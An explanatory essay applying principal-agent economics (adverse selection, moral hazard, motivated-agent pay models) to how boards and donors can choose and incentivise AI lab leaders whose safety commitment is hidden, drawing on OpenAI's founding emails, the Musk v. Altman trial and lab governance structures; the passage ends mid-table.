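# Selecting and incentivising AI lab leaders whose safety commitment cannot be observed

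## The problem of choosing a leader whose motives are hidden

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. A lab's leaders, meaning the chief executive and the few colleagues who share the final say over training and release, decide how long to test a new model and whether a worrying result justifies holding it back. Holding a model back costs money and lets rivals catch up. Boards, trustees and donors who care about safety therefore want leaders who will accept such losses, but they have to choose without being able to see who would.

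Suppose a board has two finalists for chief executive, Ames and Boyd. Both have run large engineering organisations. Both say that safety comes first and promise to delay any model that fails its safety tests, and their referees back them up. Two years later, a model worth billions in sales fails a test. A six-month delay would lower the chance of a serious accident, but the chief executive would lose pay, standing and influence worth $50 million to them. Ames would give up as much as $80 million for that reduction in risk, so she delays. Boyd would give up only $10 million, so he ships the model and justifies this by arguing that the test was flawed. The amount each would give up is, roughly, their safety commitment. The board could not tell them apart in the interviews, because neither had to give up anything to make the promise.

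Outsiders face much the same problem with real lab leaders. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called on the whole industry to slow the release of new capabilities, and Anthropic has since released another model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's position as being that slowing down does no good unless the whole industry does it. A leader deeply committed to safety who thought a lone pause useless would act this way, but so would one who mainly wanted to keep selling models.

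### Hidden type and hidden action

In economics, a principal is someone who relies on another person, the agent, to act on their behalf. In an AI lab, the principal is whoever chooses, rewards or removes the leader for the sake of the mission, such as a board, a body of trustees or a donor. The leader is the agent and knows things the principal does not.

Before the appointment, the board cannot see how much Ames or Boyd would give up for safety. This lasting trait is the candidate's hidden type, and the problem it causes is called adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where an insurer that offers everyone health cover at one price attracts the people who expect to be ill. After the appointment, the board cannot see much of what its leader does. It may not know whether the testing team got six weeks or six days, or whether anyone softened the summary that reached the directors.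 This is hidden action, and the problem it causes is called moral hazard. That term also comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may take less care over where he parks.

Hidden type calls for better selection, while hidden action calls for better rewards and monitoring. A board that knew which finalist was Ames could appoint her and mostly leave her alone, since she delays the model for her own reasons. A board that already has Boyd can try to change his incentives. He values the lower risk at $10 million and the delay costs him $50 million, so he is better off delaying if he gets a bonus of more than $40 million for it.

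Each problem makes the other harder to solve. A board that does not know which kind of leader it has hired has to offer the bonus anyway, and if the leader is Ames, it pays $40 million for a delay she would have made for nothing. If the leader is Boyd and the board cannot see into the testing process, he can announce a six-month safety delay for a model that the engineers needed six more months to finish anyway, and collect the bonus. A board that chooses well can monitor its leader less, but monitoring makes up for a bad choice only to the extent that the board can see what is happening.

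### Why a lab is harder than an ordinary firm

Every company has some version of this problem. A retailer's shareholders cannot see whether a new chief executive is diligent, but they get sales figures every quarter, bear the losses themselves, and can replace her after a bad year. The principal of an AI lab may have none of these advantages.

When accidents are rare, a clean record is weak evidence that a leader is careful. Suppose a careless leader runs a 1 per cent chance of disaster at each major release and a careful leader runs 0.1 per cent. The chance of twenty releases without a disaster is 81.8 per cent under the careless leader (0.99^20) and 98.0 per cent under the careful one. A board that started at even odds and then saw twenty clean releases should put the chance that its leader is careful at 0.980 / (0.980 + 0.818), or about 54.5 per cent, a rise of less than five points. The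 board would learn more from near misses and internal test results, if it receives them.

*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors Brett McDonnell and Alan Rozenshtein (2024), describes AI safety as one giant negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the company. It points out that a lab which loses control of a dangerous system threatens everyone, not only itself. An example with invented figures shows how this affects a leader's incentives. Suppose a lab is worth $1.1 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at the price of its first public share sale, according to The Tech Portal. Releasing a model now carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and a delay costing the company $30 billion would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the world is better off if the lab waits. But shareholders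 can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss on the shares is only $11 billion, and a leader who serves them faithfully releases the model now. Shareholders would also suffer some of the wider damage, but the company's accounts don't record that.

Some of the damage might also be irreversible, and firing the leader afterwards would not repair it. The usual method of giving someone small responsibilities first may not work either, because the decisive choice may come only once. Boyd will pay up to $10 million for safety, so he makes every delay that costs him $5 million, just as Ames does. Their records differ only when a delay would cost Boyd more than $10 million, and by then the board has already put one of them in charge. The argument needs only a small chance of a very large catastrophe, though people disagree a great deal about how likely one is.

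Outside regulation could make the leader's motives matter less. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect regulators to struggle because regulators know less than the labs do, companies may capture them, and research can move abroad. They are not especially confident in company structure as a substitute, and warn that an unusual structure could give regulators a false sense of security. They suggest combining the two, for example by letting a government appoint one or a few of a lab's directors.

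### The legal forms

What a principal can do depends heavily on how lawyers have set up the company.

A nonprofit has no owners and cannot pay out its profits. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and no shareholders can vote them out or sue them. That shields the mission from investors but leaves few people able to correct a board that goes wrong. Having no shareholders also makes it hard to raise the money that training AI models requires. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to bring in money, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

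A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how to balance them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this legal structure does little by itself, since a company can use its public purpose as a pretext with little legal constraint.

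A controlling foundation or trust is a separate body, set up for a mission, that can choose some or all of a company's directors. It goes further than a statement of purpose because it determines who makes the decisions. Denmark has many companies controlled this way, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the evidence on them as mixed but fairly positive. They report that these companies do about as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk, but that there is less evidence on their social performance. Controlling foundations and trusts differ in how much they gain financially when the company does well. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share with no economic rights, and its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The OpenAI Foundation held equity and share rights in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to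 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so a delay that hurt the company would also shrink the charity's endowment.

Founder voting shares give founders more votes than their money alone would buy. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, the public's shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and Musk holds around 94 per cent of Class B, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41 per cent of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Whatever their motives, founders with such shares can refuse investors who want a faster launch as easily as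 directors who want a slower one.

### Who controls the labs in late 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that has not yet listed its shares. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, and the Foundation owned about a quarter. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has traded on Nasdaq since November 2026; its trust elects four of its seven directors, and its seven co-founders together cast 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, The Tech Portal reports. Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no shares of its own for outsiders to buy. Meta, a listed company, does its AI work in-house, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the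 votes, according to Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*. SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2026, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, and Elon Musk controls roughly 85 per cent of SpaceX's votes.

### When a principal gets to choose

AI founders have mostly appointed themselves as leaders, although boards formally choose chief executives. Founders or co-founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started their own company. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its draft prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That may be true, but no outside body compared them with other candidates.

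A principal therefore has a real chance to act only when funding a lab, appointing or removing its chief executive, naming directors, or approving pay or a change of structure.

Funders have the earliest chance to set conditions, and a funder who asks for nothing then may get nothing later. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024 without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board. Investors in a $6.6 billion round late that year required that their money turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company, according to Business Standard. A donor or investor who cared more about safety could set conditions that strengthen the nonprofit structure instead of loosening it, as these terms did, if the lab needed the money badly enough.

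Appointing and removing leaders are the most direct ways to address this problem, but they are the least available at a lab with a strong founder. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. Mint judges it nearly impossible to fire Musk from SpaceX without his own support. SpaceX responds in its prospectus that he has been a driving force behind its growth and innovation. Musk himself has seen a case for limits on his control, at least at his car company Tesla. In July 2025 he said he wanted enough control to steer Tesla but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

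Openings to name directors come up more often and draw less attention. In July 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports. Their careers say plenty about their grasp of finance and very little about how they would vote on delaying a profitable model, so whoever names directors faces the Ames and Boyd problem again. Leaders can also have a hand in the naming. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board committee that deals with nominations, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

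A board can use pay to specify what it wants from a leader. Dastin and colleagues report that SpaceX's directors tied stock awards for Musk to milestones that include a market value of up to $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. A board could in principle attach safety conditions to such awards. But its approval means little if the directors are too close to the person they are paying. In 2024 a judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion Tesla package after finding that the board had lacked independence when it granted the award, though a ruling in December 2025 restored it.

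Changing a company's legal structure reopens questions that are normally treated as settled, and it can bring in outside principals. OpenAI needed an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure in October 2025. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning over the restructuring, the nonprofit gained three powers in those talks: it can halt the release of a model, it has the sole right to hire the company's directors, and it has a non-exclusive right to fire them. OpenAI's *Our structure* says more simply that the nonprofit Foundation can replace directors at any time. The two accounts are compatible, but "non-exclusive" means that someone else can also remove a director, including one the Foundation wants to keep.

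## What safety commitment is, and what can be mistaken for it

Ames would give up $80 million to remove a particular risk, and Boyd would give up $10 million. Both would give up more to remove a larger risk, so these sums depend on the size of the risk as well as on the person. To compare people, it helps to measure commitment as the amount of money, lead time or power a leader will give up to spare other people each dollar of harm.

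### Commitment as a rate of exchange

Call this rate s. Let H be the expected harm that a delay avoids, which is the fall in the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Let C be what the delay costs the leader personally, with lost power and standing priced in dollars too. The leader delays when

s × H > C

Suppose the six-month delay lowers the chance of a $10 trillion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. Then H is $10 billion. Ames's limit of $80 million gives her an s of 0.008, so she will give up at most 0.8 cents of her own to prevent a dollar of harm to others. Boyd, with an s of 0.001, will give up at most 0.1 cents. Someone with an s of 1 would mind a stranger's loss as much as their own, so even Ames is far from impartial. The table compares Ames and Boyd in five decisions, using invented figures.

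| Decision | Harm avoided (H) | Cost to the leader (C) | Most Ames would pay | Most Boyd would pay | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more week of testing | $1 billion | $0.5 million | $8 million | $1 million | Both |
| Letting in outside testers | $2 billion | $1 million | $16 million | $2 million | Both |
| Holding back a minor product | $5 billion | $4 million | $40 million | $5 million | Both |
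| Delaying the main model six months | $10 billion | $50 million | $80 million | $10 million | Ames |
| Stopping all training for two years | $20 billion | $400 million | $160 million | $20 million | Neither |

A board cannot tell which leader it has from the first three decisions. It cannot tell from the last one either, because Ames also refuses when the cost is high enough. The two leaders decide differently only when the cost to the leader is between 0.1 and 0.8 cents per dollar of harm avoided. A decision is therefore expensive here when its cost is high relative to the harm it avoids. Whether a leader gives up $2 million to avoid $1 billion of harm would also distinguish the two, although the sum is small. But a board rarely knows H or C well enough to identify such cases, and a leader who knows the board is watching can deliberately behave well until the stakes are high.

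The formula leaves out people who won't trade safety for other goals at all. A leader might refuse to release any model that fails a certain test, whatever the consequences, and no single trade-off rate describes that person.

### The email of September 2017

OpenAI's founders put a version of this question to each other in writing. In the summer of 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise enough money to compete with Google. Musk wanted to own most of the shares, control the company and be its chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the founders' emails while fighting a lawsuit he had brought. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading AI researcher, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another co-founder, Greg Brockman.

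The two men told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgments fully because "we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity that training tries to minimise, so they meant that they could not tell what he was aiming at. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They also asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people can.

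Musk replied within nine minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but did not answer the questions about his motives. Two days later Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish. She wrote that he wanted ten days away to work out how far he could trust them. Her note appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a transcription of the court exhibits on the forum LessWrong.

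Altman gave a fuller answer in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit came to trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive and confronted him with the email. "I was thinking about running for governor at the time," Altman said (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he was answering a narrower question about what "political goals" referred to. He dropped the idea in late 2017, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. He has also said that he became chief executive only because others asked him to, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*.

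The remark about running for governor explains the political goals but not why the title mattered. Altman may have wanted the post for its own sake, or also as a check on Musk. The email gives the second reading some support, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Altman had stood his ground over long-term control of AGI while they were ready to ignore the problem. Even a truthful yes to the question about AGI would not have shown them how committed he was to safety, since someone can want above all to build AGI and care little about whether it is safe.

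Sutskever and Brockman also doubted their own motives. They admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had realised this only during the negotiation. If people can be wrong about their own motives, a board can't rely on a candidate's answer even when it is sincere.

### Belief about the risk

H is the leader's own estimate, so a leader's conduct depends on what they believe as well as on what they would give up. Suppose Ames thinks the six-month delay lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.01 percentage points. H falls to $1 billion, the most she would pay falls to $8 million, and she releases the model. Suppose Boyd thinks the delay lowers the chance by 1 percentage point. His H is $100 billion, he would pay up to $100 million, and he delays. A board that promoted the leader who delayed would choose Boyd, who is the less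 committed of the two.

Beliefs about the benefits of AI matter in the same way, because a delay also postpones whatever good the model would do. According to a 2025 profile in Big Technology, Dario Amodei's father died in 2006 of a rare illness, and within four years a medical breakthrough turned it from 50 per cent fatal to 95 per cent curable. Amodei told the interviewer that he gets angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down, because his father died before the cure was found.

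A leader with that experience may put a high value on the good that a delay would postpone. If Ames valued that good at $6 billion, she would think the delay worth only $4 billion to the world and would pay at most $32 million for it. She would then release the model, though her commitment would be unchanged. According to the profile, other people in Silicon Valley think Amodei wants to shape AI to his liking and shut out the competition.

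A board can reduce this confusion by asking its leader to write down a risk estimate, with reasons, long before there is a model to sell. If the estimate drops just as a profitable model becomes ready, the directors should worry, though the drop would not prove that the leader was lying. One commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that Musk, and probably Altman, believe they are doing the best thing for humanity, because people tend to believe what suits them. If that is right, a leader with weak safety commitment can sincerely believe that the risk is small.

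### Competence and candour

Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman's motives but not his ability. Just before raising their doubts, they wrote that whenever they were stuck he had found an answer that "turned out to be deep and correct". A leader can also be committed to safety but less able. Suppose Ames accepts the $50 million loss and delays for six months, but her team runs the wrong tests and avoids only $1 billion of expected harm. Boyd, a better engineer, notices a fault that his team can fix in three weeks. The fix costs him $5 million and avoids $6 billion of expected harm, and he goes ahead because he would pay up to $6 million for that. He has avoided six times as much expected harm as Ames, at a tenth of the cost to himself. A board would be right to want Boyd's skill, but that skill protects the public only while safety costs him little.

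Candour towards the board is also separate from safety commitment. Suppose Ames expects her directors to overrule a delay, so she exaggerates a test result to frighten them into agreeing to it. She has deceived her board even though she is highly committed. A leader can also be candid without being committed, for example if he tells the directors that he will put revenue ahead of safety.

Secrecy is hard to interpret for the same reason. Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023, Sutskever, then a director, sent other directors a memo criticising Altman as a disappearing email. He hid the memo from Altman so that he could be frank with the board. He said under oath that he had feared a leak and had thought dismissal appropriate, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

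At the 2026 trial, Molo listed four former colleagues, including Sutskever, who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived people, The Mendocino Voice reports. Altman disagreed with them, blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Even if his accusers are right, their testimony doesn't show how much he would give up for safety. Dishonesty would still matter, because directors learn most of what they know about a model's risks, and about the cost of delaying it, from the leader. If they can't believe those reports, they can't judge the leader's commitment, beliefs or competence, so a board has good reason to insist on candour from every candidate.

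### The wish for power

In the formula, C includes any loss of power. Suppose the delay would also lose Ames influence that she values at another $40 million. Her total loss would then be $90 million, more than the $80 million she would pay, so she releases the model, even though she cares about safety as much as before. Low pay may also fail to keep ambitious people out of the post, because the post brings power at any salary.

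People who want control in order to keep AI safe are harder to judge. Sutskever testified that Musk thought he needed tight control of OpenAI because his other companies had suffered whenever he gave some up, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'Hair-Raising' Conditions*. That is a claim about competence, and it may be sincere. Altman opposed him, writing to the co-founders that no one person should control the world's first AGI, as Courthouse News' *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI* reports. But Altman also wanted to be chief executive, so he had a reason to resist Musk whether or not he objected on principle to concentrated power.

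To tell the two motives apart, one can ask whether the person would be content for someone equally careful to hold the power instead, or ask them to accept a binding limit. Musk wrote to Sutskever on 13 September 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and that his influence would fall to 25 per cent once the board had sixteen members. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's account that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary. Musk's side pointed out at the trial that new investment would have diluted his majority stake. But dilution would have reduced his control only if the company kept raising outside money, so it was a weaker assurance than a contract with an end date.

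### Change over time

Musk may have meant what he wrote. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would keep absolute control as AGI came closer "despite current intent to the contrary". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman had the same worry because, in his experience with startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. No test at the time of appointment can catch a later change of intent, because the candidate is telling the truth when tested.

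A leader who keeps early promises and breaks later ones may have become less committed, or the promises may have become more expensive to keep. If several years in office halve Ames's s to 0.004, she will pay no more than $40 million for the six-month delay and will release the model. If her s stays at 0.008 but the company grows until the delay costs her $500 million, she will also release it. The directors would see the same broken promise in both cases. Replacing her might help in the first case, but in the second, a successor with the same commitment who faced the same cost would also release the model.

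OpenAI's history is open to both readings. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that the organisation's biggest tool was the moral high ground, and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". Just over a year later OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury this was the only way to raise the money that safe and powerful AI requires. If so, the founders kept their aim and changed only how they funded it. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial pitting him* reports Musk's testimony that by late 2022 he feared Altman was trying to "steal the charity". The change of structure alone doesn't show who is right, because a founder who had stopped caring about the mission would also have needed the money.

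### "Better us than them"

A leader can also be fully committed and still decide to race, on the grounds that a rival would be worse. Altman made an early version of this argument to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

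1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not this lab does.
2. How safe that AI is depends on which lab gets there first.
3. This lab is more careful than its rival and would remain so under the pressure of a race.
4. Racing makes this lab much more likely to get there first.
5. Racing does not make the rival so much more careless that the gain disappears.

Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose the rival's AI would carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The lab's own would carry 4 per cent if it took its time and 6 per cent if it raced. The lab gets there first 20 per cent of the time if it goes slowly and 60 per cent if it races. The total risk is then:

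- going slowly: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%
- racing: 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 7.6%

On these numbers a delay adds to the harm instead of avoiding it. H is negative, and no leader should delay, however committed.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the rival responds to the race by cutting its own tests and its risk rises from 10 to 14 per cent, racing gives a total of 9.2 per cent and going slowly is safer. Going slowly is also safer if the lab has underestimated its own risk when racing and the true figure is above 8 per cent. If the two labs are in fact equally careful, each with a risk of 6 per cent when racing and 4 per cent when not, then the total is 6 per cent when both race, 5.6 per cent when only one slows down, and 4 per cent when both do. The argument for racing therefore depends mostly on the belief that the other lab is worse. Leaders are poorly placed to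 judge that, and the leader of each lab may believe it of the other when at most one of them can be right.

Brockman's January 2018 email contains a more basic objection: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." If no lab yet knows how to make AI that could kill everyone safe, being more careful than other labs helps little, and having more time matters more than being ahead.

OpenAI's founding is a disputed example of how rivals respond. One commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* blames OpenAI for intensifying a race in which Google's DeepMind had previously had no real competitor. Musk has since started xAI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Altman could answer that other companies would have entered anyway, a claim nobody can test.

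A board learns little about a leader from hearing him make this argument, whether or not it is sound. Boyd wants to release the model for the money, but he can tell his board, in the same words as Ames, that a less careful lab would otherwise take the lead. He gives up nothing by saying so, and the argument supports what he already wanted to do. Suppose 80 per cent of committed leaders and 90 per cent of careerists would use the argument in his position. A board that started at even odds should, after hearing it, put the chance that its leader is committed at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47 per cent.

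The board can learn more by asking what would make the leader stop racing. Someone who races only because the rival is worse has no reason to continue once a safer lab pulls ahead, or once the rival agrees to a slowdown that both sides can verify. That leader should be willing to name the rival, write down the risk estimates behind the comparison, and commit in advance to stopping if the facts change. A careerist can agree to this too, but has something to lose if the board can enforce it.

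OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. According to the New Yorker article that Zvi quotes, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands when the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft in 2019. Altman agreed to the demand. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger, so OpenAI could not have merged with a safer rival unless Microsoft allowed it. By the article's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until a colleague confirmed it to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

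## Self-selection through pay and mission

Boyd can promise to put safety first without giving anything up, but he would lose income every year if he took a badly paid job. A board can therefore set the terms of the post so that only committed people want it. Economists call this self-selection, because the candidates sort themselves. The usual proposal is to pay less than other employers, on the theory that anyone who still wants the job must care about the mission.

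### Paying someone who cares about the result

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) works out how to pay a motivated agent, meaning someone who values the mission's success apart from any pay. In a simple version of the model, one board wants one leader to carry out a project, such as building an AI model that passes every safety test, and the project either succeeds or fails.

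The leader chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of success. Effort costs the leader e²/2, so each extra bit hurts more than the last. The board sees the result but not the effort. Success is worth π to the board and θ to the leader, and the board adds a bonus b if the project succeeds. It cannot fine the leader for failure, so pay never falls below zero. The leader's expected gain is

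e × (b + θ) − e²/2

A little more effort brings in b + θ and costs e, so the leader stops where e = b + θ. Caring about the mission therefore produces the same effort as a bonus of equal value. The board's expected gain is

(b + θ) × (π − b)

A higher bonus makes success more likely but costs the board more each time the project succeeds. These two effects balance when π − b = b + θ, so the best bonus is b = (π − θ)/2. If the leader values success at least as much as the board does, the best bonus is zero. The table shows the results when success is worth 1 to the board.

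| Leader's value of success (θ) | Best bonus (b) | Effort (e) | Board's gain | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A leader with a θ of 0.6 works harder than one with a θ of 0, for less than half the bonus. If boards and leaders differ in this way, the organisations that pay the largest bonuses will get the least effort. Those organisations pay large bonuses because their leaders do not share the mission, and the bonuses do not cause the low effort. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why for-profit hospitals in the United States rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do.

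These bonuses are right only if the leader has no better offer. Suppose another employer offers the leader with a θ of 0.6 a job worth 0.405, which is more than the 0.32 in the table. The board then has to raise the bonus to 0.3, and effort rises to 0.9. A leader with a θ of 0 and the same offer needs a bonus of 0.9 and also chooses an effort of 0.9, so the committed leader now costs the board less but works no harder. *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* (Ghatak, 2026) describes the bonus in this case as taxing away what the agent gains from being motivated.

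AI labs are probably close to this second case, because rivals bid heavily for the same people. Fortune reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was paying its workers an average of $1.5 million in stock. A safety-minded lab that competes for those workers can expect to pay less because of its mission, but it still has to pay a lot.

### Matching the leader to the mission

A person's θ depends on which mission they are working for. In Besley and Ghatak's model, agents value success more when they agree with the organisation about what it should do. Suppose one lab's mission is to be careful and another's is to be fast, and each has hired a leader who would rather run the other. Each leader has a θ of 0.2 at their current lab and would have 0.6 at the other. If they swap, each leader's gain rises from 0.18 to 0.32 and each board's from 0.36 to 0.64. Because everyone is better off after the swap,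 Besley and Ghatak conclude that only well-matched pairs are stable.

For an AI lab, this means that a leader's enthusiasm for AI is not enough. A leader who is excited about building AGI will work very hard for little money, but will put that effort into building AGI even if the board wanted caution.

Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone's type is "perfectly observable", but a lab's board can't observe a candidate's type. Candidates do know their own type, so the board can use pay to screen them. Suppose the careful lab offers a bonus of only 0.2, which suits a leader who shares its mission. Someone who cares only about money would put in an effort of 0.2 and gain 0.02, compared with 0.125 at an ordinary firm. A leader who prefers speed would gain 0.08, compared with 0.32 at the fast lab. Both would go elsewhere, so the board doesn't have to identify them.

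This works only if the leader cannot change the mission after arriving. A leader who prefers speed might accept poor terms at the careful lab in order to turn it into a fast one. Even a board that keeps control of the mission may be tempted to compromise on it. In an example where the two sides can write the mission into the contract, Besley and Ghatak find that the principal does best by choosing a mission halfway between what each side wants, because the agent then works harder. A safety-minded board with a leader who prefers speed would have to give up some safety to get that extra effort.

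Candidates worry, in turn, that the board will abandon the mission once they have joined. Besley and Ghatak argue that this worry can keep motivated people away or discourage those already there. They suggest this is a reason to have trustees who guard the mission, and perhaps to promote insiders.

### How a good match can resist change

Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching can entrench resistance to change. With the best bonus, the board's gain is (π + θ)²/4, where π is the value of success to the board and θ is the leader's enthusiasm. Suppose a reform would raise π from 1 to 1.2 but lower θ from 0.6 to 0.3 because the leader dislikes it. The board would reject the reform, because its gain would fall from 0.64 to about 0.56. If the leader worked only for money (θ = 0), the board would accept it, because its gain would rise from 0.25 to 0.36.

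Whether this resistance is good for safety depends on the reform. If a lab is full of people who joined because they wanted to be careful, they will resist investors who want to cut testing, but they may also resist evidence that their favourite kind of testing does not work. If a board chooses a leader for her faith in one safety method and the evidence later favours stopping training instead, she may fight the change because she is committed to the mission as she understood it when she joined.

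Besley and Ghatak expect people in an organisation to become less motivated and less productive when outsiders change its mission. Donors face this problem when they attach conditions to a gift. A donor who wants a safer lab may therefore do better to fund people who already share that goal.

### The case for low pay

Handy and Katz (1998) argued that a nonprofit can get better managers by paying less than corporations do. Donors cannot easily see whether a manager serves the cause, and a low wage drives away people who want the job for the money. Handy, Mook and colleagues explain in *The Moral High Ground* (2007) that this argument built on earlier work by Eckel and Steinberg, in which managers want income, perks and the public good their organisation produces. Eckel and Steinberg wanted to attract managers who care more about the public good than about income or perks. Low pay makes the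 job less attractive to people who want income, but it does not deter those who want perks.

The argument requires that nonprofit managers actually give up pay, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Stanford Social Innovation Review (2004) summarised a study which found that nonprofit employees earned 11 per cent less than for-profit workers on average, but about the same for the same work. People who earn as much as they would elsewhere have not shown that they care about the mission. But DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) found lower wages in Californian nonprofits, and the gap widened as skill rose, which makes their result more relevant to a chief executive. A wage gap alone, however, cannot show whether the people who accept lower pay are more committed or less able. Field experiments that vary the advertised pay and compare the applicants test this more directly.

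An organisation that pays little can lose able managers, who usually have better offers. Delfgaauw and Dur (2010), in *Managerial Talent, Motivation, and Self-Selection into Public Management*, modelled an economy in which people differ in managerial ability and in their wish to serve the public. Unless demand for public services is very high, private firms reward ability more, so a relatively large share of the ablest managers choose the private sector. In the model this sorting is efficient, and raising public salaries to private-sector levels to attract abler managers costs more than it is worth.

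That conclusion may not carry over to an AI lab, where one leader's mistake could do enormous damage. Suppose two committed candidates each value the mission at $300,000 a year. One has ordinary ability and could earn $500,000 elsewhere, while the other is exceptional and could earn $900,000. A post paying $300,000 is worth $600,000 to each of them, so the ordinary candidate accepts and the exceptional one refuses. The board would have to pay more than $600,000 to hire her. At that salary, people of ordinary ability who care only about money would apply too, so the board could no longer tell who is committed by who applies. Ghatak lists screening for both ability and motivation as an open question in the field and warns that it "may be tricky".

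### When some candidates want power

The leader of an AI lab also gets power, fame and influence, which economists call private benefits of control. These benefits are much larger at a lab than at most charities.

Suppose 20 per cent of the candidates for a post are committed to safety, 70 per cent want money and 10 per cent want power. All of them could earn $500,000 a year elsewhere. The committed candidates value the mission at $300,000 a year, and the power-driven ones value the power at $400,000. The table shows what the post is worth to each group at different salaries, in thousands of dollars a year. Candidates apply if the post is worth more than 500 to them.

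| Salary | Worth to the committed | Worth to the money-driven | Worth to the power-driven | Who applies | Committed share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
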